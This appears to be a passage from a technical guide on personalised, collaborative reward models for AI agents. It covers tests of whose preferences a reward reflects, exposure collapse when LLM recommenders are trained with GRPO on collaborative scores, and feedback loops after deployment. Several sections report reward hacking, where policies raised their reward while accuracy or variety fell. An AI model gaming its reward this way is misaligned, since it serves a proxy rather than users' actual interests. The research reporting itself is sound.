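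To find out which reason applies, the assistant can show popularity counts for a random half of Ana's requests. If she picks popular places more often when she sees the counts, they influence her. After each visit, the assistant can hide other people's ratings and ask whether she would make the same choice again. If she is at least as satisfied with the choices she made with the counts visible as with the others, the assistant has little reason to correct for their influence. If she is less satisfied, seeing the counts leads her away from what she wants, and the assistant should give those choices less weight in her reward.

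## Testing whose preferences the finished reward reflects

The finished reward may reflect other people's tastes more than Ana's, even if the designer corrects for conformity. Overall accuracy is a poor test of this, because people agree about many pairs of responses. A reward can therefore predict most of Ana's choices without containing anything specific to her.

Four tests give more precise answers, and two of them have published versions. Choi and colleagues separated the pairs that everyone ranks alike from those that people dispute, and Eldagla and colleagues planted known preferences in a dataset and tried to recover them. The other two tests, removing neighbours and comparing the reward with one fitted only to the user's own data, follow from how collaborative rewards work.

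### Common and contested pairs

In Choi and colleagues' test with simulated users who valued either helpfulness or honesty, a single reward shared by all users was almost as accurate as CoPL. This result puzzled them, so they looked at contested pairs, in which different groups of users rank the two responses in opposite order. The table shows accuracy by type of pair.

| Method | Common pairs | Contested pairs | All pairs |
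|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 74.52% | 49.86% | 61.82% |
| VPL | 72.73% | 50.26% | 61.11% |
| PAL | 70.82% | 49.79% | 59.95% |
| CoPL | 71.23% | 56.89% | 63.81% |
| Separate reward for each true group (the "oracle") | 71.86% | 57.68% | 64.53% |

The shared reward was bound to score about 50% on contested pairs. It ranks each pair the same way for both groups, so with groups of equal size it is right for half the users. VPL and PAL did no better, although both use information about the user. CoPL gained 7.0 of the 7.8 points that separate the shared reward from the oracle, which is good evidence that its reward distinguishes the two groups.

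CoPL was 3.3 points less accurate than the shared reward on common pairs, with an uncertainty of about 1.6 points. Which method has the higher overall accuracy therefore depends on the share of pairs that are contested, which was about 52% in this test. If that share were below 32% and the accuracies stayed the same, the shared reward would score higher overall, but it would still be useless wherever the groups disagree.

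The mix also affects comparisons between papers. This dataset, UF-P-2, is still a standard benchmark, and *Using Context Is Not Enough* reports results on it. But the original version of UF-P-2 leaves out the pairs on which both groups agree, whereas Choi and colleagues' version includes them.

To run this test, a designer must know which group each user belongs to. That is easy with simulated users, but with real users it requires many people to compare the same pairs. Even a perfect score would show only that the reward separates groups, and Ana's preferences could still differ from those of everyone else in her group.

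### Removing neighbours

To measure how much Ana's reward depends on particular people, the designer can remove a neighbour, recompute the reward and count the pairs of responses whose order flips. In CoPL's graph model, this takes little compute for a new user. Her score for a response is a weighted average of her neighbours' scores, so removing one neighbour only requires rescaling the other weights.

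The numbers below are invented. Ana's three neighbours are Dev (weight 0.5), Elif (0.3) and Farah (0.2). Each entry is the first option's score minus the second's, so a negative number means the second option scores higher.

| Pair | Dev | Elif | Farah | Ana's reward | Without Dev | Without Elif | Without Farah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea house or noodle bar | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
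| Market tour or late morning in the garden | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Pottery class or department store | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Harbour walk or museum | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 1.0 | −0.1 |

Removing Dev flips two of the four pairs, removing Farah flips one and removing Elif flips none. The most worrying flip is the market tour, which the reward predicts Ana would choose 73% of the time with Dev included and 27% of the time without Dev. Removing Farah flips the harbour walk, but its probability only moves from 52% to 47%. The designer should therefore record the size of each change as well as the number of flips.

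A flip shows that the ranking depends on Dev, but it doesn't show leakage, because Ana may enjoy early markets as much as Dev does. The designer can use the flip to decide what to ask her. One question about the tour and the garden could correct her reward, while a question about the tea house would probably confirm what all three neighbours already suggest.

Rescaling the weights removes only part of Dev's influence. Dev's choices also helped train the embeddings of the responses and the other neighbours, so a full test requires deleting Dev's records and retraining. Retraining can flip pairs even when the data is unchanged, because it starts from random values. When Eldagla and colleagues trained a reward from ten random starts, the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 after 1,500 steps and 0.9999 after 10,000, where 1 means identical. The designer should train to convergence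 and also retrain with nobody removed, to count the flips that occur anyway.

Counting flips is also more reliable than comparing two models' parameters, which can differ even when the models give similar scores. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a shared reward to each half of a group of 941 users. The two rewards' directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but their scores had a correlation of 0.92, and the reward from one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own reward did.

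Removing people one at a time can miss the influence of a group. If fifty neighbours booked the same hotel because it was on a list, removing one of them will hardly change the hotel's score. The designer should also remove whole sets of users, such as everyone who booked from that list.

### Comparing with the user's own data

Removing neighbours' data measures how much Ana's reward depends on other people. To test whether that dependence helps her, the designer can fit two rewards to the records before a chosen date, one using her neighbours' data as well as her own, and one using only hers. The better reward is the one that predicts more of her choices after that date.

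The comparison should also include a reward shared by all users, because a collaborative reward could beat one trained only on a user's own scarce data and still be worse than no personalisation. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested personalised methods on PRISM participants who were not in the training data. A shared reward predicted 77.9% of these participants' held-out choices, while the personalised methods predicted between 52.8% and 74.3%.

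One person's choices are rarely enough to settle the question. Suppose Ana makes twenty later choices and the two rewards agree on fourteen of them, so only the other six can distinguish the rewards. If the collaborative reward is right on five of those six, it would do at least that well by chance 11% of the time. The designer therefore has to combine results from many users, which shows whether borrowing helps people in general but leaves Ana's own case uncertain.

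Ana's later choices must also be independent of the reward under test. If the assistant used the collaborative reward to decide what to show her, she could choose only from options that reward scored highly. The assistant should instead offer her options from both rewards in random order and hide popularity counts and predictions. Even then, a win for the collaborative reward means only that borrowing helps on balance, because a gain on the tea house may have made up for a loss on the market tour.

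### Planting a known preference

Nobody knows a real user's true reward, but a designer can create a simulated user whose reward is known. This user might share all of a large group's tastes except one, such as early starts. The designer writes a rule for the user's choices, adds a few of the resulting labels to the data and trains the reward, then tests it on pairs where the user and the group disagree. The designer can repeat this with 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 labels about early starts to find how many are needed before the reward usually matches the user's choices.

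The shrinkage rule gives a figure to compare with the result. Suppose the simulated user prefers late starts by one point and the neighbours prefer early starts by one point on average. With a borrowed weight of *B*, the expected estimate of the user's preference is

$$(1-B)\times 1 + B\times(-1) = 1-2B$$

This is positive only when *B* is below one half, which happens once the number of labels exceeds $s^2/t^2$. That ratio is 16 for the close-knit neighbours in the earlier example, so a user who disagrees with them would need more than 16 labels on the subject before the estimate had the correct sign on average. A system that needs far more labels borrows more from neighbours than the rule recommends. For a new user, CoPL might never recover the preference, as explained earlier.

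### Reward Basis Decomposition

Reward Basis Decomposition is Eldagla and colleagues' method for splitting each user's reward into a shared part and a personal deviation. Like LoRe, it starts from the numbers $e(x,y)$ that an existing reward model assigns to a response. The score for user *u* is

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

The matrix *V* turns these numbers into a few base rewards. The weights $\bar w$ are the same for everyone, and $\delta_u$ is the user's personal deviation from them. Training fits all three together and penalises large values of both the shared and the personal part. Unlike in LoRe, the weights can be negative. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero shows how much the personal part contributes.

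On real data, the personal deviations contributed almost nothing. The shared part improved on the existing reward model by about 3 percentage points in the main Community Alignment test, which had 200 users with a median of 225 comparisons each. The personal deviations didn't help even the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons, and removing the penalty on the deviations made no difference. New users with 50 comparisons scored 66.1% with a fitted deviation and 66.6% without one.

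The researchers also scored each user's choices with a reward fitted to a different, randomly chosen user. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, the other user's reward predicted the choices about as well as the user's own, so the useful information in these personal rewards came from the whole population.

The method did much better on planted preferences. Eldagla and colleagues created 60 users who each liked some of ten qualities, such as a particular style, and disliked others. In one test, the reward fitted to a user predicted 91% of that user's choices, compared with 58% for a randomly chosen other user's reward and 52% for a single shared reward. In a second test, they planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, with 15 comparisons per user, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

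The PRISM test is easy because every planted user shares their taste with a whole group. The 60 invented users are closer to the case of an unusual person, and the method was worse at telling them apart. About half of the fitted rewards matched some other user's true preferences better than those of the user they were fitted to. Neither experiment measured how many labels an unusual user needs.

A designer can also inspect the shared part. On Community Alignment, it gave higher scores to responses that were confident, helpful and fluent, among other qualities, and response length did not predict people's choices. The labels for these qualities are less certain than the accuracy figures, because they can depend on which language model wrote the contrasting examples used to define them. When the researchers used a different model, the direction for "repetition" reversed.

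### What Personalized RewardBench measures

Designers who cannot collect their own test data can use a public benchmark such as *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026). It contains 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and with a list of points the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote one answer that covers these points and one that avoids them. A reward model passes if it gives the first answer a higher score. Human annotators rated how well each answer met the user's criteria, giving an average of about 4.9 out of 5 to the answers that cover the points and 1.5 to those that avoid them.

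Gemini 3 Flash itself did best of the models that Ma and colleagues tested, scoring 72% to 76% depending on the subject. It scored 98% to 99% when given the user's list of points. The tests included no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.6, so current models may do better.

These scores need a different baseline from the usual 50%, because the best models reached them without seeing anything about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between personal criteria and general standards for a good answer. The preferred answers were also better in general, with annotators rating them 4.9 to 5.0 for helpfulness and the others 4.3 to 4.6. Adding personal information didn't reliably help. An ordinary reward model with three billion parameters scored 69% to 71% without a summary of the user's history and 68% to 69% with one.

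The benchmark also cannot show whether a collaborative reward reflects Ana's preferences or her neighbours', because it has one question per user and no second user who prefers the rejected answer. Ma and colleagues could have tested this by scoring the same two answers against several users' lists.

### Whether a better score means a more satisfied user

Ma and colleagues checked whether their benchmark predicts the quality of an agent's output. They used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and also to train that language model. Another language model then graded the answers against each user's list. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these grades was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for training.

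Both figures are higher than those of two older benchmarks, but with only six models a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The reward model with the lowest accuracy, 54%, led to the second-best answers in both tests. Training also omitted the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, and with four of the six rewards the trained model answered questions about the arts worse than before. The users never rated an answer, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have been more satisfied.

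Rezk and colleagues compared outputs with what users had written and found no useful link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the output. The task was to write a title for a researcher's abstract in that researcher's style, with the reward guiding the choice of each word. Reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 points produced titles of almost identical quality. Showing the language model some of the researcher's earlier titles worked better than any reward. But the accuracy figures in this test are weak evidence about personal taste, because the rejected titles belonged to other papers and a reward model could identify them by their subject.

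*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports a better result for choosing among complete responses. On all nine datasets, a personalised ranking model picked the best of 64 outputs more successfully than four general reward models, with success again measured by similarity to a reference text. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, people rated personalised responses no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while language-model judges widely preferred the personalised ones. A designer therefore needs ratings from the agent's own users before claiming that a more accurate reward has made the agent better for them.

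### Reporting results for the worst-served users

As with shrinkage, a good average on any of these tests can hide poor results for the people most exposed to leakage. Suppose ninety users rank a set of contested pairs one way and ten rank them the other way. A reward that always matches the majority's ranking scores 90% on average but 0% for the ten. A reward that is right 80% of the time for everyone has a lower average but is far better for the ten.

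Testing each user on only a few pairs can easily make a reward's accuracy for the worst-served users look too low. Choi and colleagues tested each existing user on ten pairs. If a reward's true accuracy were 62.6% for every user, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 35% by chance alone. The designer can avoid this error by using half of each user's test choices to identify the worst-served tenth and the other half to measure accuracy for that group.

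The test data must also include enough of the people whom the reward is likely to serve badly. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) drew 1,000 test cases from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant and set a minimum share of 10% for groups such as adolescents and rural users. Most of the cases came from people who rarely or never rate responses. A collaborative reward has to rely most on other people's behaviour for these users, and a test set made only from recorded ratings would hardly include them.

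For users with plenty of data, a designer can report individual results. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Garbacea, Wang and Tan ranked language models separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. For everyone else, the designer can report accuracy on contested pairs by group. These results can include the average, the accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users, and the shared reward's accuracy for the same people.

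## Training an agent on a collaborative score

An agent trained on a reward that differs between users can still treat them much alike, because it may learn more from some parts of the score than from others. The clearest evidence comes from recommenders built on language models. They read a shopper's history and generate the next item to suggest, and a collaborative filtering model scores each suggestion to provide the reward.

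### Earlier signs of reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when a policy earns a higher reward without getting better at what the designer wanted. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, saw it when they trained a small language model on scores from SASRec, a widely used model that predicts a shopper's next purchase from earlier ones. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell. On Amazon data about industrial products, the trained model's top ten suggestions included the shopper's actual next item in 8.9% of cases, compared with 10.9% for SASRec itself. When the language model was trained instead with a reward of 1 for the right item and 0 for any other, the figure was 17%.

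Tan and colleagues' final method, ReRe, combines the rule with a penalty for wrong items to which the model assigns high probability. They also tried rewarding suggestions whose text resembled the right item's, but this reached only 5.9%. That reward doesn't use other users' choices, so borrowed preferences cannot be the only cause of reward hacking.

In *MiniOneRec*, Kong, Sheng and colleagues (2025) describe an open-source framework for such recommenders. Accuracy also dropped there when SASRec's scores replaced part of the usual reward, and they suggested that reward hacking was the cause. Four people worked on both papers, so the results are not fully independent.

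Neither paper established which part of the collaborative score causes the problem. In May 2026, *Echoes in Filter Bubble* still listed popularity bias in recommenders trained by reinforcement learning as future work. Li and colleagues studied it in November.

### Splitting the score in two

Li and colleagues write the score of item *i* for user *u* as

$$r(u,i) = m(i) + \varepsilon(u,i)$$

Here $m(i)$ is the item mean, the item's average score over a fixed sample of users' histories. The personal residual $\varepsilon(u,i)$ is the item's score for this user minus that average. An item with a high mean gets a high score for almost everyone, whatever their tastes.

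The researchers first trained the policy, a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, to predict the next item in users' histories. They then ran 400 steps of GRPO, in which the policy generated 16 suggestions for each history and SASRec, whose parameters were frozen, scored them. The data came from Amazon reviews in two categories, Beauty (15,750 test users and 7,819 items) and Sports (19,679 test users and 10,052 items). The last item in each user's history was the test item.

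A language model needs a way to name each item. Li and colleagues tried content-based identifiers, which are short codes derived from an item's description, and a separate token for every item. The results below are for content-based identifiers unless stated otherwise, and each is an average over three runs.

The hit rate is the share of users whose test item appears among their ten suggestions. The researchers measured variety by counting the different items that came first in at least one user's list. They call it exposure collapse when this count falls by at least 30% from its level before reinforcement learning.

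### How the suggestions narrowed

| Reward | Beauty: different first items | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: different first items | Sports: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 1,317 | 8.51% | 840 | 4.73% |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 8.49% | 840 | 4.76% |
| Right item, with a penalty for likely wrong ones | 1,659 | 8.76% | 788 | 4.95% |
| Collaborative score | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
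| Item mean only | 32 | 3.18% | 15 | 3.06% |
| Personal residual only | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |

On the Beauty dataset, training on the collaborative score cut the number of different items recommended first by more than a third, while the hit rate barely changed. A designer who checked only accuracy would have missed this loss of variety. On the Sports dataset, the number of different first items fell by four fifths, and accuracy fell too.

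Accuracy held up better on Beauty than in Tan and colleagues' experiment. That may be because Li and colleagues had already trained their policy to recommend items and then used a much lower learning rate.

The random reward shows that reinforcement learning alone doesn't cause the collapse. A lack of personal information in the scorer doesn't explain it either. When SASRec ranked the catalogue directly for the same users, it put 3,407 different items first on Beauty and 1,356 on Sports. Its hit rate on Beauty was 6.95%, compared with 1.30% when every user got the same list, ordered by item mean.

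A policy that maximised this reward perfectly would give each user the item SASRec scores highest for them, because the penalty for changing the policy was very small. Its recommendations would then be about as varied as SASRec's. The collapse must therefore come from what the policy learns before it reaches that maximum. The item mean probably pushes the policy towards the same items for every user, while the residuals push it in different directions for different users. A small model with 400 training steps would learn to favour the shared items before it learned the differences between users.

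Training on each part separately supports this explanation. On Beauty, training on the item mean alone left 32 different first items, and training on the residual alone left 1,830. These runs show that the item mean contributes to the collapse, but they do not measure how much of the original drop from 1,317 to 837 it caused.

In the one Beauty run where the researchers examined item popularity, fairly popular items lost first place to even more popular ones. The median popularity of the items that lost first place was at the 81st percentile of the catalogue, compared with the 90th for the items that kept it.

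### Why a baseline for each user leaves the item mean in place

GRPO already subtracts an average, so it might seem to remove the item mean. It turns the reward of each suggestion into a training signal as follows:

$$A_i = \frac{r(u,i) - \bar r_{\text{group}}}{\sigma_{\text{group}}}$$

where $\bar r_{\text{group}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{group}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. All the suggestions in a group are for one user, so GRPO subtracts the same number from every item's reward. Apart from the scale, the difference between two items stays the same:

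$$r(u,i) - r(u,j) = [m(i) - m(j)] + [\varepsilon(u,i) - \varepsilon(u,j)]$$

An item whose mean is four points higher than another's keeps that advantage for every user. Zhang and colleagues' PARPO baseline has the same limitation.

Suppose Ana's assistant is choosing between the observation tower and a little-known bamboo workshop. The tower scores 5.2 for her and has an item mean of 5.0. The workshop scores 2.5 for her and has an item mean of 1.0. Her average score over the whole catalogue is 2.0.

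| | Tower | Workshop | Tower's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative score | 5.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| After subtracting Ana's average | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| After subtracting the average of these two | 1.35 | −1.35 | 2.7 |
| After subtracting each item's own mean | 0.2 | 1.5 | −1.3 |

Only the last row reverses the order. Ana's score is about average for the tower but well above average for the workshop. The assistant would become more likely to suggest the tower if trained on the collaborative score, and the workshop if trained on the residual.

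Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Reasoning for LLM-based Recommendation*, use a more elaborate adjustment that subtracts the user's mean score, divides by the user's standard deviation and caps the result at ±3. Li and colleagues tested this adjustment on its own and got 699 different first items on Beauty and 205 on Sports, compared with 837 and 169 for the plain score. GRPO would have cancelled the subtraction and division, so only the cap or chance could have caused these differences.

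### Centring and standardising each item

The direct remedy is per-item centring, which subtracts the estimated item mean $\hat m(i)$ and so trains the policy on the residual alone. Per-item standardisation also divides by the standard deviation of the item's scores across users, $\hat\sigma(i)$:

$$\text{standardised reward} = \frac{r(u,i) - \hat m(i)}{\max(s_0,\, \hat\sigma(i))}$$

The floor $s_0$ prevents very large rewards for items whose scores hardly vary. If the standard deviation of scores is 0.4 for the tower and 2 for the workshop, Ana's standardised scores are 0.5 for the tower and 0.75 for the workshop. The workshop still scores higher, but by much less than after centring alone.

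On Beauty, standardisation left 1,915 different first items and centring left 1,830. On Sports, standardisation left 1,652 and centring left 699. The larger gain on Sports seems to come from the spread of scores, because an item whose scores vary widely can earn a large reward from the users it suits, even after centring. Before reinforcement learning, the first items in the Sports lists stood on average at the 75th percentile of the catalogue for spread. After training, the average was at the 91st percentile with the plain score, the 86th with centring and the 71st with standardisation.

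The improvement did not depend on SASRec. Li and colleagues tested four scorers on both datasets with both kinds of identifier. The plain score reduced variety in all sixteen combinations, and both corrections left more variety than the plain score did. With a separate token for every item, however, neither correction restored the original variety on Sports. The count fell from 463 to 168 with the plain score, to 266 with centring and to 366 with standardisation.

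Two larger language models showed the same pattern on Beauty. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the plain score reduced the number of different first items from 841 to 648, while the hit rate rose from 7.44% to 7.77%. The 23% fall is below the 30% threshold for exposure collapse, but it shows that suggestions can narrow while accuracy improves. Standardisation raised the item count to 1,452.

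The corrections take little work when the catalogue is fixed. The designer calculates the item means once, before reinforcement learning, and does not change the scorer. Li and colleagues used 4,000 histories to estimate the means, but 500 gave almost the same variety on the Beauty dataset.

### When the item mean is worth keeping

Removing the item mean also removes information about what people want. SASRec is trained to predict the next item, so the difference between two of its scores is a difference in log-probability. The tower's lead of 2.7 points means SASRec assigns it about fifteen times the workshop's probability of being Ana's next choice, but centring gives the workshop the higher reward. If the tower is popular because it is good, this may leave Ana worse off, which is why Zhao and colleagues kept quality in their scores when they removed conformity.

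The accuracy results support this objection on Beauty, where the hit rate fell from 8.43% with the plain score to 8.13% with centring and 8.18% with standardisation. Only the drop from centring was statistically significant in every run. On Sports, the hit rate rose from 4.18% to 4.33% with centring and 4.64% with standardisation. With a separate token for every item, both corrections raised the hit rate slightly on both datasets.

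Standardisation helped some users and hurt others, which the averages don't show. For Beauty shoppers whose test items were in the middle three-fifths of the catalogue by popularity, it raised the hit rate from 3.15% to 4.01%. For those whose items were in the most popular fifth, it lowered the rate from 15.56% to 14.16%. That is about 57 more hits among the 6,586 shoppers with mid-popularity items and about 96 fewer among everyone else. On Sports, the hit rate for mid-popularity items rose from 0.54% to 1.49%.

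The test cannot measure how much quality the corrections discard. If people bought a popular cream because others had bought it, a policy gets credit for predicting a copied choice when it suggests that cream. Some of the lost hits may be copied choices, and others may be creams the shoppers would have liked best anyway.

A designer doesn't have to remove the whole item mean. Li and colleagues also subtracted only part of it:

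| Share of the item mean removed | Beauty: different first items | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: different first items | Sports: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
| A quarter | 1,075 | 8.48% | 264 | 4.43% |
| Half | 1,349 | 8.50% | 364 | 4.56% |
| Three quarters | 1,624 | 8.41% | 552 | 4.39% |
| All | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |

Removing half of the item mean gave the highest hit rate on both datasets. On Beauty, it also restored the variety that the policy had before reinforcement learning. In Ana's case, it would reduce the tower's score to 2.7 and the workshop's to 2.0, leaving the tower slightly ahead. Removing three quarters would put the workshop ahead. Doubling the item mean instead sharply reduced both variety and accuracy.

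Across the four combinations of dataset and identifier, correcting only the 1% of items with the highest means (79 items on Beauty) recovered between 27% and 44% of the variety that full centring added. Correcting the top 10% recovered between 63% and 77%. Phasing the correction in during training worked less well than a constant partial correction of similar average strength, so it is better to apply the correction from the start.

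More variety is not always an improvement. With another of the four scorers, standardisation on Sports raised the number of different first items from 412 to 3,079 but lowered the hit rate from 4.75% to 3.92%. A designer who chose the correction that gave the most different first items would have picked standardisation here.

### Keeping general quality in an agent's reward

The objection is stronger for an agent that writes plans or carries out tasks. Almost everyone wants a plan with correct opening times, so a good collaborative score will be high on average for such a plan. Suppose a competent plan scores 3.2 for Ana and 3.0 on average, while a plan that sends people to closed museums scores −2.5 for her and −3.0 on average. Centring subtracts the average, which leaves 0.2 for the competent plan and 0.5 for the bad one, so the policy learns to prefer the bad plan.

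A designer who subtracts the whole mean from such an agent's score therefore needs a separate reward for general quality. Without one, subtracting only part of the mean is safer. Subtracting half leaves the competent plan at 1.7 and the bad one at −1.0.

The residual also has to contain information about the user. It did in the shopping data, where SASRec's personalised ranking found far more of the right items than ranking by item means did. But in Eldagla and colleagues' tests on people's choices between language-model responses, personal deviations added almost nothing to a reward shared by all users. An agent trained only on such deviations would learn mostly noise. Before centring, the designer should check that the full score predicts held-out choices better than the item mean alone.

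A new travel plan written by an agent has no catalogue entry, so the designer would have to estimate its mean score, which they could do by scoring it for a random sample of other users. If scores for one plan vary between users with a standard deviation of 1, a sample of twenty gives a standard error of 0.22. That may be accurate enough, but the designer would have to score every plan twenty more times during training.

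### Popularity penalties and other remedies

A simpler correction lowers an item's reward more the more often people have chosen it. Li and colleagues ranked items by popularity from 0 to 1 and subtracted up to three points. This left 1,377 different first items on Beauty, with a hit rate of 8.52%, and 349 on Sports, with a hit rate of 4.47%. Both per-item corrections produced more variety, but the penalty did about as well as removing half the item mean. A designer who can't calculate item means could reasonably use the penalty.

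However, popularity is an imperfect substitute for the item mean. The logarithm of an item's purchase count accounted for 38% of the variation in item means on Beauty and 67% on Sports. A penalty based on purchase counts cannot correct for high scores that the scorer gives an item for reasons other than popularity.

Another common defence against reward hacking is a stronger penalty for moving away from the original policy. Increasing the penalty tenfold made almost no difference, leaving 847 different first items on Beauty and 192 on Sports. It was probably still too weak. In one of the slower Beauty runs, the policy's divergence from the original was 0.47. At the stronger coefficient of 0.01, the penalty would be about 0.005, while GRPO scales the rewards in each group to a standard deviation of 1. A much stronger penalty would preserve more variety, but it would also limit how much the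 policy could learn from the personal part of the reward.

When the right answer is known, the designer may not need a collaborative reward. With SASRec as the scorer and content-based identifiers, no version of the collaborative reward clearly beat the half-billion-parameter policy's hit rate before reinforcement learning. The reward for naming the right item clearly beat it on both datasets, though the researchers used a higher learning rate for that reward. A travel plan usually has no single right answer, which is why designers turn to other users' choices.

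Combining the two kinds of reward may work better than using either alone. Hu and colleagues add their collaborative score to rewards for producing the right title and for useful intermediate steps. Removing the collaborative score generally lowered accuracy on the two datasets they examined. They didn't measure variety, so the higher accuracy could have come with less varied suggestions.

Accuracy can also improve when a frozen scorer supplies the entire reward. In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had a scorer rank 32 suggestions for each user and gave a reward of 1 to the top five and 0 to the rest. They added a small amount of ordinary training on users' actual next items and kept the version that did best on validation data. Their method raised the hit rate from 6.8% to 7.5% on Beauty, from 5.7% to 7.9% on Toys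 and from 3.7% to 4.9% on Sports. GRPO with the same rewards gave smaller gains.

Ranking the suggestions limits how much a very high item mean can add to the reward, but the mean still affects which items reach the top five. The paper doesn't report variety either, and it lists popularity effects in the scorer as an unsolved problem.

### How far the evidence reaches

All of Li and colleagues' results come from old shopping records and language models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The test item is something a person chose from what the shop displayed, so a policy gets no credit for suggesting something better that the person never saw. Nobody asked the shoppers whether they preferred the more varied suggestions. The records can't show whether narrower suggestions would have narrowed people's later choices.

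Larger models might learn the personal part of a score more easily. The two larger models in the study still lost variety, but both are far smaller than the models behind current agents.

Live evidence on learned rewards is scarce and concerns a different question. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a deployed video recommender whose developers considered its learned reward model "susceptible to reward hacking". In a live test, training on that reward model increased watch time by 0.54%, and training on users' actual responses increased it by 0.61%. Watch time is a weak measure of whether the videos suited each viewer, and the test did not separate the shared part of the reward from the personal part.

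## Watching for narrowing after the agent is in use

Li and colleagues measured exposure collapse against a fixed record of past purchases. Once people use an agent, though, its suggestions influence what they choose, and their choices become training data for the next version. An agent that passed every test before release can therefore still narrow what people see and do, so the designer has to keep measuring this after release.

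### How a suggestion becomes evidence

Suppose Ana asks for something to do on Saturday. The assistant offers her the tea house, a pottery class and the fish market tour because her neighbours liked them, and she picks the tea house. Her choice is evidence that she prefers the tea house to the other two, but not of how she would rank it against the hundreds of places the assistant left out.

The assistant then adds a line between Ana and the tea house to the interaction graph. The visit counts as her own data, and it makes everyone else who went there her neighbour. Because Ana is a neighbour to other people too, her visit also counts in the tea house's favour in the rewards of anyone else linked to the ceramics gallery. After the next round of training, the assistant is more likely to offer the tea house to all of them. Chen and colleagues divide this loop into three stages (collecting data,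 learning from it and serving the results) and warn that it intensifies biases over time.

The loop also makes Ana's reward look more personal than it is. After twenty accepted suggestions, she has twenty-four recorded choices, and the shrinkage rule with *k* = 4 lowers her neighbours' weight from 0.5 to 0.14. Yet her neighbours' records had determined the options for twenty of those choices.

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, worked out where a simple version of this loop ends. A group of similar customers chooses between two products, one customer at a time. Without recommendations, each would choose the first product with probability *p*. The system recommends whichever product the group has bought more often, and each customer accepts the recommendation with probability *r*. The chance that the next customer buys the first product is then

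$$p(1-r) + r \ \text{ while it leads}, \qquad p(1-r) \ \text{ while it trails}$$

Suppose 70% of Ana's group would choose a late morning in the garden over the market tour, and people accept half of all suggestions. Then 85% choose the garden while it leads, but only 35% do while the tour leads. The first few choices largely decide which option stays ahead. In Fleder and Hosanagar's solution for these values, the garden's share settles at 85% in about 73% of cases and at 35% in the other 27%.

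A reward trained on either record would be wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a true preference of 70% for the garden corresponds to a lead of 0.85 points. A recorded share of 85% would give the garden a lead of 1.73 points, and a recorded share of 35% would put it 0.62 points behind. More data would not correct the error, because the recorded share has settled at the wrong value. With these preferences, the tour can stay ahead only if people accept more than about 29% of suggestions. At lower rates the garden always ends up ahead, but its recorded share is still above the true 70%.

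In the model, people are as likely to accept a bad suggestion as a good one. Ana would probably turn down the market tour more often than this implies, which would weaken the loop.

### Two meanings of "filter bubble"

People often call this danger a "filter bubble", but they use the term for different outcomes. Tech Policy Press' *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops* lists several definitions and points out that findings based on different definitions are not comparable. Eli Pariser, who popularized the term, meant "a unique universe of information for each of us", which makes people less alike. Others mean a fall in the variety that one person sees, which can happen while people become more alike.

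*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which four people each consume a different item from A, B, C and D. A recommender then leads all four to consume A and B. Each person now consumes twice as many items, but all four consume the same ones, and nobody consumes C or D any more.

Fleder and Hosanagar found a milder version of this in a simulation of 50 consumers and 50 products. Consumers preferred products close to their own tastes and knew about only some at first. They bought products for 200 rounds without recommendations and 200 with them. A recommendation told the consumer about a product and made it temporarily more attractive. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs. The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated sales are, from 0 when all products sell equally to nearly 1 when a few products account for almost all sales.

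| | Different products bought per person | Gini coefficient of sales |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 1.67 | 0.72 |
| Standard collaborative filter | 1.47 | 0.81 |
| Collaborative filter that discounts popular products | 1.83 | 0.74 |

With the filter that discounts popular products, individuals bought a wider range than before, yet total sales became more concentrated. The products they discovered were new to them, but others had already bought them. The standard filter narrowed the range individuals bought and also made total sales more concentrated.

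A designer shouldn't use the Gini coefficient alone to judge how alike customers are. If every customer bought every product equally often, the coefficient would be 0 even though the customers were identical. Fleder and Hosanagar also compared customers' purchases directly and found that the purchases had become more similar.

The results depended on how persuasive the recommendations were. When a recommendation only informed customers about a product, the standard filter raised the Gini coefficient by 1.4% and the discounting filter lowered it by 1.4%. Customers also found products closer to their tastes. When recommendations were very persuasive, sales rose but customers bought products further from their tastes. A rising acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that an agent is serving its users better.

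### Retraining on the agent's own effects

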